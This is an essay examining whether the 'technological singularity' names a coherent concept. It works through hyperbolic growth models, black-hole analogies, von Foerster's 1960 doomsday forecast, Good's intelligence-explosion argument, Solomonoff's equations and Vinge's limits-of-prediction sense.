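# Whether the Technological Singularity Is a Coherent Concept

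## What a singularity is, and what it would take for the concept to be coherent

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which machines that design better machines break the continuity of technical progress, so that people can no longer follow how new designs come about. The term goes back at least to 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in use, including accelerating technology in general, the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, a limit on forecasting, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, people have used the term inconsistently, and researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as intended) no longer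 use it much.

Most arguments about the singularity are about whether and when it will happen. We first have to ask whether the term describes anything that could happen, because a forecast of an unspecified event cannot turn out true or false.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or grows without bound. The standard example is 1/x. As x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.001, 1/x grows from 1 to 10 to 1,000, and it exceeds any given number if x is a small enough positive number. At x = 0 the function has no value, because division by zero is undefined. The singularity is a property of the formula and involves no paradox, but whether anything in the world follows the formula all the way to that point is a separate question.

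The best-known physical singularities are those of black holes, regions whose gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. A body becomes a black hole when it shrinks below a critical radius, about three kilometres for the Sun and a little under a centimetre for the Earth. Two features of a black hole matter for the analogy with technology, and they are easy to confuse.

In general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity), measures of the curvature of spacetime grow without bound towards the centre of a black hole, and the path of anything that falls in stops after a finite time, with no possible continuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) reports that many physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there, although some accept the singularity as a real feature of the world.

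The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary inside which light can no longer escape to the rest of the universe, and it lies well away from the centre. No physical quantity becomes infinite there. A traveller notices nothing unusual as she falls through it, but a distant observer receives her signals further and further apart and never sees her cross. Local measurements could not locate the horizon even in principle, because its position depends partly on what will fall in later.

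Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of 1916 contained an infinity at the horizon as well as at the centre. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts that physicists took decades to show that the infinity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates and that a better choice removes it. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre.

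Physics has no agreed, strict definition of a singularity either. The natural candidate is a place where curvature becomes infinite, but where the geometry breaks down there is no longer a "place" to speak of. The most widely accepted definition refers instead to paths that come to an end, and it also has problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some authors want a single rigorous definition, while others, including the physicist Robert Geroch, reply that general relativity works perfectly well without one. So the lack of an agreed definition does not by itself make a concept incoherent. But physicists who disagree about the word still share the equations of general relativity, and they can check a proposed definition against exact solutions. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of technological progress, so a definition of the technological singularity has to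 specify more of what the concept means.

### Growth that reaches infinity

The usual mathematical starting point is a rule of feedback. Let A stand for some measure of technology or of machine intelligence, and suppose that the speed at which A grows depends on how large A already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate of change of A. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the power r sets the strength of the feedback. With r = 0, there is no feedback and A rises in a straight line. With r = 1, doubling A doubles its rate of change, and with r = 2, doubling A quadruples that rate.

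Long-run growth depends on how long each doubling takes. When r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many of these equal doublings, so A stays finite at every date. When r is greater than 1, growth is called hyperbolic, and each doubling is shorter than the one before by a fixed proportion. For r = 2, with k = 1 and a start from A = 1, the doublings take 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 units of time and so on. These add up to 1, so A passes every finite level before time 1.

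With the same starting values, the solution for r = 1 is A = e^t, where e is about 2.72, and the solution for r = 2 is A = 1/(1 − t). The second formula is 1/x again, with x as the time remaining.

| Time | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no value |

The two curves are still fairly close halfway to the critical date, but they are far apart near that date. The exponential does not reach 100 until about time 4.6. Even weak feedback can produce an infinity. Starting from A = 1, the infinity occurs at time 1/((r − 1)k), so with k = 1, a power of r = 1.1 only delays it to time 10. Each doubling then takes about 93 percent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

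The formula 1/(1 − t) still gives values after time 1, such as −1 at time 2, but they are useless as a forecast, because a quantity whose rate of change is always positive cannot fall from 100 to −1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solutions that Blow Up* (2011), which works through this same curve, treats the pieces before and after time 1 as two separate solutions, since no continuous path connects them. A solution that starts at A = 1 therefore cannot be continued past time 1, but this does not mean that nothing happens in the world after that time. On the physical reading in NYU's *Blow-up* (2026), a set of course notes on differential equations, the equation stops being accurate at some time before the critical date, because the thing it models cannot become infinite.

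Some growth theorists have argued roughly that this makes the equation worthless for technology. In work that Sandberg reviews, they required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from nothing at a finite date in the past. A power above 1 violates the first requirement and a power below 1 violates the second, which leaves only the exponential. Sandberg objects that the argument assumes the equation must hold for all time, which is a strange demand to make of a highly simplified model. A hyperbola might fit a stretch of history well and then stop fitting. Ord defends such models on the same ground and adds that he is not sure anyone in the field believes the infinity will occur. This defence seems right, but if the infinity is only an artefact of the model, its date doesn't mark an event. Anyone who still wants to call something "the singularity" then has to say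 what that something is.

### Jumps, steep climbs and lost understanding

A "break" in history can mean several things. A true discontinuity is a jump, as when a lamp goes from off to on with no intermediate brightness. The hyperbolic curve has no jump before time 1. It is as smooth at time 0.99 as at time 0.5, and it ends at time 1. An exponential curve has neither a jump nor an end. It also has no particular point where it becomes steep, since the "knee" that people see in a plotted exponential moves when someone redraws the graph with a longer time axis.

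Slow and steady change can also look like a jump. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below it. People are poor at telling one level of subhuman ability from another, so they see almost no progress for years. They are then surprised when machines pass through the narrow human range, even though the machines have improved at a constant rate throughout.

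A break in human understanding is also separate from the rate of growth. A laboratory's machines could produce a steady one new design a year without anyone being able to work out how they arrived at it. Growth could also be hyperbolic for a while with engineers understanding every step. The growth equation has no term for what people understand, whatever the value of r.

### Three senses of the term

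In the growth sense, the singularity is the date at which some measure of technology or intelligence rises towards infinity, or a period in which that measure closely follows a curve that would do so. A singularity in this sense resembles the centre of a black hole.

In the prediction sense, the singularity is a date beyond which people today cannot forecast events. This date resembles the event horizon of a black hole. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge did the most to popularise this sense.

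In the comprehension sense, the singularity is the point at which human designers can no longer understand how machines produce designs. Neither the event horizon nor the central singularity of a black hole closely resembles this point, and the definition doesn't involve infinity.

The term "intelligence explosion," often used alongside these, refers to rapid, self-reinforcing progress in AI that comes from AI systems improving AI. It is a mechanism that might bring about a singularity in any of the senses above or in none.

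### Coherent, possible, likely

The phrase "a town north of the North Pole" is made of ordinary words, but no place could fit it. By contrast, engineers know exactly what a perpetual-motion machine would be, which is how they can show that nobody will build one. An asteroid strike that destroys a capital city next year is intelligible and physically possible, but very unlikely.

Critics of the singularity often address a different one of these levels from the one they intend. For example, the argument that growth always meets limits is about possibility or likelihood, and it presupposes that the concept makes sense. The objection that nothing real becomes infinite refutes a literal version of the growth sense, but not definitions that do not mention infinity. Sandberg regrets that the word has led people to assume that a mathematical singularity must be involved and to dismiss the subject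 as unphysical. Defenders can make the opposite mistake. Evidence that AI is improving quickly raises the probability of several dramatic futures, but it does not show that "the singularity" refers to one of them.

### Tests of coherence

A coherent definition should pick out a point or a period. The boundaries can be vague, as they are for the Industrial Revolution, whose first day historians can't name. But the definition has to separate some times from others, and a good deal of the literature is unclear on this point. Sandberg notes confusion over whether what matters is an event, its uniqueness in history, the process that leads to it, or the long trend as a whole. A definition that gives a date at which some quantity becomes infinite easily meets the requirement, but one based on exponential growth alone does not, because every stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape as every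 other.

The concept of a technological singularity also needs, at a minimum, a statement of what would count as evidence for or against one having happened. Without it, two people who agreed on every fact about machines and society could still disagree about whether the singularity had happened, and nothing could settle the matter. Requiring that observers be able to detect the singularity directly may be too strict, since a black hole's event horizon has an exact definition even though no local measurement can find it. Physicists can still state what would have to be true across the whole of spacetime for a horizon to lie in a given place.

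The shape of a growth curve also depends on the measuring scale, and intelligence has no natural unit. Ord's example is chess programs, whose progress is roughly a straight line in Elo ratings, the standard ranking points. Elo is a logarithm of an underlying measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. The date at which a curve goes to infinity depends less on the scale. The natural logarithms of the hyperbolic values 2, 10 and 100 are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and they still grow without bound as time approaches 1.

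Other changes of scale do remove the infinity. Ord's example is reliability. Suppose A is the average number of tasks a machine attempts up to and including its first mistake. Values of 2, 10 and 100 correspond to success rates of 50, 90 and 99 percent. When A follows the hyperbola, the success rate rises in a straight line and reaches 100 percent at time 1, where A becomes infinite. This is a coordinate singularity, like Schwarzschild's infinity at the horizon. Relabelling time can have a comparable effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if cosmologists dated events by the logarithm of the universe's age, the Big Bang would be at minus infinity and nobody would be inclined to think of it as a first moment. Anyone who defines the singularity by a curve therefore has to name the measure and justify choosing it over the alternatives.

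Finally, the parts of a definition have to be consistent with each other. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so a writer who plots one can't use it to predict a date of infinite progress. Combining the growth sense with the prediction sense creates a less obvious conflict. If A followed the hyperbolic law, anyone who knew k, r and the present value of A could calculate its value at any later time before the critical date. An author who wants both senses therefore has to identify something other than A that nobody can foresee.

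## 1958–1985: Growth that reaches infinity on a date

The best-known early use of "singularity" for the future of technology is one sentence in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that this progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people could not go on living as they had.

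In this sentence, Ulam names no date, no growing quantity and no cause for the acceleration, and he doesn't mention machine intelligence. He reports the conversation in his own words, so it isn't clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". It may be a mistake to read much into the exact wording. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste" to meet a deadline, although he expected to have time for changes.

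Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point around which a function of complex numbers comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small the region you look at. This is different from growth to infinity. If Ulam meant the term in this sense, it suggests wild behaviour, which has more to do with failed prediction than with growth. But he may have used "essential" only to mean "fundamental", and the rest of the obituary doesn't make clear which he meant.

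Von Neumann's own account of accelerating technology, the 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, concerns a different problem. He argued that the industrial revolution had continued safely since the eighteenth century because it could keep spreading over more territory and into larger political units, and that this room ran out in the first half of the twentieth century. He was explicit that safety had reached a limit but technical progress as such had not. Ulam's sentence is compatible with that essay and with all three senses of "singularity," so it does not define any of them.

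### The doomsday equation

Two years after the obituary, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. It made a forecast about the number of people on Earth that included a mechanism and a date. *Doomsday* starts from the usual account of how populations grow. If each member adds to the population at a fixed rate, growth is exponential. In a crowded environment, the rate per head falls as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The population then levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle.

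Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed that people are different because they communicate. People who communicate can form coalitions, and a population that is linked closely enough acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition copes better with hazards and improves living conditions, so the growth rate per head should rise with the number of people. They wrote this as a power law. With N for the population and a and p for constants, the rate per head is aN^p, and the growth of the whole population is

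dN/dt = aN^(1 + p)

This is the feedback rule dA/dt = kA^r again, with people in place of technology and 1 + p in place of r. Any positive p makes the growth hyperbolic.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after throwing out figures that seemed to be copies of one another. The best fit put p at about 1.01, so r is almost exactly 2. The resulting formula is

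N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where T is the number of years left until 2026.87. The typical error over two thousand years was about 7 percent. Since the power of T is so close to 1, the formula says roughly that the population equals 179 billion divided by the years remaining, and that it doubles each time half of the remaining time has gone by.

The decimal .87 falls on 13 November 2026, which is a Friday and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The margin of error was 5.5 years in either direction, so the choice of day was a joke, and much of the paper has the same tone. The three engineers argued that people had always developed enough technology to feed themselves, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Their practical proposal, made at least half seriously, was a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to a little above two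 children. The subtitle also made the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two millennia.

They also asked how accurately earlier observers could have predicted the date with the same formula and the evidence of their own time. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The hyperbola therefore seems to summarize the past very well. Ord notes supporting evidence from the economist Michael Kremer (1993), who found population growth rates roughly proportional to population over most of the last million years. But we can't infer from this that the mechanism will keep working. Run backwards, the formula gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that the formula fails that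 far back, because the assumption about communication loses its meaning.

### How the population left the curve

The table compares the population given by the formula for the start of each year with the approximate actual population. The last column is the formula's yearly growth rate at that moment.

| Year | Formula (billions) | People alive (billions) | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
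| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too low. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between the original paper and its predicted date. But annual growth had peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fallen, whereas under the formula it would pass 2 percent in 1977, reach 3 percent around the end of 1993 and keep rising. The population was far enough ahead to hide the slowdown until the forecast caught up in the mid-1990s.

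The cause was a fall in birth rates. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the old pattern as a cycle in which more people produce more technology and better technology supports more people, and dates its end to the 1960s, when population growth slowed. In the original paper, von Foerster and colleagues treated the growth rate per head as a reflection of the standard of living, so anything that improved living conditions would also speed up growth. That assumption failed after the 1960s, when living standards in most of the world kept rising while families became smaller. A larger population may still have produced more inventions, but these no longer led to more people.

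As of early October 2026 the date is five weeks away, and the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the world population remains finite. An infinite population could never have been observed, so its absence does not refute the formula. Even if the population had followed the curve until 2025, from about May of that year it would have had to double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy to stay on it. About eleven hours before the critical moment, there would have been one person for every square metre of land. The population would therefore have had to fall below the curve before 13 November in any case.

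So the date in such a model is only the latest time at which the model could stop being true. This model failed about thirty years before its date, for a reason not included in its equation, and nothing unusual will happen to world population on 13 November 2026. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long historical trends, has similarly interpreted the critical dates of such curves as marking roughly when acceleration gives way to slowing.

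Von Foerster's forecast still works well as a concept. Its measure has a natural unit (people), so nobody can remove the infinity by choosing a different scale, as they could with a measure of intelligence. It gives a mechanism and a margin of error, and anyone can check it against a census. Its coherent claim, that the population would follow a certain curve until close to 2027, was false.

### Good's argument

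The British statistician I. J. Good replaced people with machines in the feedback loop and dropped the equation. The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes only a few lines. The philosopher David Chalmers later treated it as the basic argument for a singularity, in *The Singularity*. Its steps are these:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
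2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion," which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

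The third step holds unless the first ultraintelligent machine is already about as good as a machine can be. If people designed that machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve its own design.

The fourth step needs further assumptions. As Ord observes, Good leaves it implicit that the process can repeat, with each machine designing the next. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, the second scores 150, the third scores 175, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 200. The five steps also leave open how long each round takes. If each took thirty years, the machines could keep improving forever without anything that anyone would call an explosion.

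Good was less certain about this than "unquestionably" suggests. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had set out a first version of the argument. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, and then, at slightly greater cost, one at "the level of the baby Newton and better." They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good thought there was probably no "ceiling" on machine intelligence, but he also noted that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time. The fourth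 step therefore depends on how the difficulty of design compares with the ability of the designers, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle.

None of this involves infinity. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science." This is a finite comparison with the historical record. It describes a period with vague boundaries, and historians could argue about whether it had happened by looking at how fast the sciences had moved. It is also a much weaker requirement than hyperbolic growth, since a sudden and lasting tenfold rise in the pace of discovery would satisfy it.

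The argument contains no date either, though Good attached dates to it. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Both forecasts failed, but this doesn't count against the argument, which concerns only what would follow if such a machine existed. Good based his dates on his impressions of progress in computing and neuroscience, whereas von Foerster derived his from his equation, so a failure of von Foerster's forecast counted against the mechanism he proposed.

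Good touched on what people could understand and foresee, but not in his five steps. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain part of the first ultraintelligent machine's behaviour, but ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In the 1962 essay he noted that people tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. By 1965, then, he had raised the ideas behind the prediction sense and the comprehension sense, but only as asides. A reader could accept the explosion and reject both asides, for instance by supposing that the machines explain their designs clearly.

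### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, tried to calculate how fast the rounds would go. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out milestones from a general theory of problem solving to a machine with human ability in several fields, then to machines with the combined capacity of all computer scientists, and finally to many times that capacity. He wanted the early machines to work on computer science in particular, because progress there would make further machines cheaper.

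At the time, the cost of a given amount of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that if artificial researchers doubled the size of the research community, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation says that the community grows by the amount spent times what the money buys. The second says that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733, which gives the familiar four-year halving when c stays at 1. Together the equations give

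dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive level of spending. Von Foerster's data had given the same exponent of 2 for population growth.

Solomonoff calculated when growth would reach infinity for three levels of spending. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and growth reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting spending by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing offsets most of the cut.

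He then made a rough estimate of the cost. A computer with the power of a human brain might cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand of them would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on corresponds to the middle case, which reaches what he called the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036. This was more an illustration than a forecast, since he allowed anything from 1 to 50 years for the first milestone alone.

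Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity this model produced. He wrote that such infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near the critical point. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling. That fall had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and for the ones not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past." He called infinity "a bit high," but thought the research community was very likely to reach a hundred times its original size.

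Most of the growth comes at the very end. Under the equation, the time left before the infinity is roughly 11.5 years divided by c, so the community passes ten times its original size about fourteen months before the critical date, a hundred times about six weeks before, and a thousand times about four days before. Solomonoff's hundredfold estimate therefore depends on the model holding until the last six weeks of an eleven-year run. That is a demanding assumption, although a model that failed two years earlier would still have described a large acceleration.

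Ord credits Solomonoff with an early version of counting AI systems as research labour, as recent economic models of AI also do. This restores the link between wealth and growth in research labour. That link broke for human population when richer societies chose to have fewer children, but a laboratory with more money can buy more machines.

Solomonoff's model has a date at which research capacity becomes infinite, but his views on human understanding and foresight were almost the reverse of those later attached to the word "singularity." He expected a severe shock, and asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's inventions all arriving in a single year. But he hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology to people, and thought people would be foolish to use any that the machines could not explain.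 He also expected these machines to predict the results of social action much better than anyone had before.

### The speed explosion

A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion without separate equations for money and researchers. It appears in Yudkowsky (1996), a post to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology. Solomonoff's paper does not contain it, though later accounts often credit him. Yudkowsky wrote that computer power doubles every two years. He argued that if computers do the research and each doubling takes them two *subjective* years, each takes half as long as the one before, and computer power goes to infinity four years after they reach human equivalence.

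A subjective year is the amount of thinking that a researcher at ordinary human speed does in a year. Suppose that the researchers are now programs that run on the computers they design. They spend two years on the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4

After each round, the total is still short of four years by exactly the length of that round. Later writers call this a speed explosion because the researchers do the same work faster and need not become any cleverer.

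The date depends on when the researchers start to benefit from each improvement, a detail the verbal argument leaves out. The total is four years if they get each improvement all at once, when a round ends. If they benefit from every small gain as they make it, growth follows dA/dt = kA² with k equal to 0.35, and it reaches infinity after about 2.9 years, more than a year sooner.

Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that improving intelligence might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that no increase in smartness is necessary, because recursive doubling of speed can outrun any task, however its difficulty scales. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument for a doubling every two subjective years.

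Hanson was right to ask for one. The historical two-year doubling happened while researchers thought at a constant speed and the industry around them grew, so it doesn't show how much thinking a doubling takes, or whether the amount stays the same. If later doublings need more thought than earlier ones, the series changes:

| Thinking needed for each doubling | Calendar years for the first four doublings | Result |
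|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinity after 4 years |
| 1.5 times the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinity after 8 years |
| 2 times the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth, no infinity |
| 3 times the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Each doubling slower than the last |

In the last two rows, speed does not grow faster than difficulty. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if the difficulty of a doubling stays constant or rises slowly. That is an assumption about how the task scales, which he said he did not need.

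The series also depends on each round being able to get shorter forever. In the four-year example, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, the twentieth takes two minutes, and the thirtieth takes about a tenth of a second. In that tenth of a second, the researchers have to design a new generation of computers, manufacture it, test it and move themselves onto it. Thinking faster shortens the design work, but does not by itself speed up chemical processes or deliveries. If any part of a round has a minimum duration, even a millisecond, infinitely many rounds take infinite time, and growth no longer reaches infinity at year four.

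## From 1983: Vinge's black-hole comparison and the limits of prediction

The definition that made the word "singularity" popular is based on the limits of prediction rather than a growth curve. It came from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, published in January 1983, as his first publication on the subject. He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared this turning point in history to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole," since people would no longer be able to understand the world beyond it.

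The idea grew out of a problem Vinge had in writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) called for a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Vinge concluded that a writer who imagines a mind greater than human reaches a place where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied." Yudkowsky quotes this account in *Vingean uncertainty*, an online reference entry. In the *Omni* piece, Vinge added that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between for its world to remain intelligible.

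A novelist has to know much more than a forecaster does, including what the characters want and how they talk. So the failure to write a story set after the singularity is weak evidence that nobody can foresee anything about that period.

### The 1993 paper

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set out the argument at length for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes:

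- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the people who use them count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on its steady progress.

Vinge based his expectation of a break on a comparison with evolution. Animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection, which has to test every solution in the real world. People can simulate solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as radically different from people as people are from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever,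 would then probably happen within a century.

This gives a reason to expect fast change, but not yet a reason why nobody could forecast it. Vinge supplied one in the 2001 interview, where he said that the results would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. After the change, events depend mainly on what the most capable minds invent and decide.
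2. To work out in advance what a mind will invent, a forecaster has to be able to think of it too.
3. People cannot think of everything that a greater mind can.
4. So people cannot work out what will happen after the change.

The second step also applies to human inventors. Nobody in 1900 could have described the transistor in detail without inventing it, but a forecaster could still have made useful predictions about the twentieth century. So the argument shows only that people cannot predict the details of some inventions and decisions, which is a narrower claim than the fourth step.

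Vinge would probably answer that greater minds differ from us in kind. He called a mind of human quality that runs faster "weak superhumanity." If it ran a million times faster, it would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in one of our days, but a person with enough time could follow all of it. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. The speed explosion produces only weak superhumanity, so it would leave people far behind, but nothing would be permanently beyond their understanding.

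### How the claim differs from Good's

Vinge quoted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and thought it captured the essence of the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Good's machine was to be docile and take instructions from people. Vinge replied that a machine that intelligent would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

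Good's intelligence explosion also requires machines that repeatedly design better machines. Vinge expected this to happen, but his argument that the future would become unpredictable requires only one kind of mind with greater-than-human intelligence, which could come from biology or computing. If surgeons raised human intelligence far above its present level once, and nobody ever improved on the result, there would be no explosion in Good's sense, but Vinge's argument about forecasting would be unaffected.

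The 1993 paper is inconsistent about this. In one place Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity," and in another he says the same of the "intellectual runaway." One can occur without the other, as the surgical example shows. He was clearer five years later. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. In the open two-week discussion that followed on the Extropians' mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge reduced his view to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress and that it would produce progress that is "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. Neither claim concerns speed. He treated a sudden change (a "hard takeoff") and a gradual one (a "soft takeoff") as different ways the singularity might happen.

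Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. In his 1993 account, engineers cannot automate the design of ever more complex hardware, so its progress levels off in the early 2000s. People have very powerful machines that never "wake up," and they would probably see the period as both a golden age and the end of progress. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he presented the singularity as one scenario among several. It requires exponential growth in hardware to continue at least long enough to create "our post-human successors," but it does not require anything to become infinite.

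So there could be evidence for or against at least the part of Vinge's singularity about superhuman intelligence. It is harder to say what would count as evidence that the period afterwards had been impossible to foresee.

### The centre or the horizon

Vinge named the centre of a black hole, but he was mostly writing about what people living before the change can find out about what comes after it. That concern and his other image, an "opaque wall across the future," both suggest the event horizon, the boundary that no signal can cross from the inside.

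However, the comparison with a black hole's centre also has some merit. The Long Now Foundation, which credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human affairs, quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down." SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes a mathematical singularity as a point where an equation stops giving meaningful results. Vinge's remark that people will have to discard their models fits this description well.

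Neither part of a black hole matches the claim in every respect:

| | Centre | Inside the event horizon | After Vinge's singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything become infinite? | Yes, according to general relativity | Not until the centre | No |
| Do the known laws of physics fail? | Probably | Not until the centre | No |
| Can outsiders calculate what happens? | No | Largely, if they know what fell in | No, according to Vinge |
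| Can outsiders see what happens by waiting? | No | No | Yes |
| Can people choose to stay outside? | Yes | Yes | Only by dying first |

The third row most damages the comparison with the horizon. An event horizon prevents observation, but a physicist far from the black hole can still use general relativity to calculate what a traveller will meet just after crossing. Vinge needs the reverse, a period that people cannot predict but can observe when it arrives.

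The last two rows reflect a difference between space and time. No signal from next Tuesday can reach us today, so in that sense every future date is beyond a horizon. People can still forecast next Tuesday because they know enough about how the world works. If forecasts about the world after the singularity fail, it will be because people don't know enough about how that world works. The black-hole comparison illustrates this failure but gives no reason to expect it.

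### A horizon that moves

The prediction sense refers to what people can forecast today, and the date of "today" keeps changing. Weather forecasters, for example, can say little about particular days more than about two weeks ahead. That limit moves forward by a day each day, so nobody thinks the weather itself will undergo a break in two weeks.

If the number of years ahead that people can usefully forecast stays the same, the limit of prediction moves forward by one year every year and nobody ever reaches it. For the limit to stay at the date of the supposed singularity, that number has to shrink by a full year every year. Ten years before the singularity, people could forecast no more than ten years ahead, and a week before it, no more than a week.

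A slower loss of foresight gives a very different result. Suppose that people could see 30 years ahead in 2000 and lost half a year of foresight each year:

| Year | Foresight (years) | Limit of forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 30 | 2030 |
| 2020 | 20 | 2040 |
| 2030 | 15 | 2045 |
| 2040 | 10 | 2050 |
| 2060 | 0 | 2060 |

In 2000, these people would say that they could not predict anything beyond 2030. When 2030 came, it would be an ordinary year, and they would be able to see fifteen years ahead. If their foresight stopped shrinking at two years, they would never reach a point where they could predict nothing, though they would probably find the world hard to plan for.

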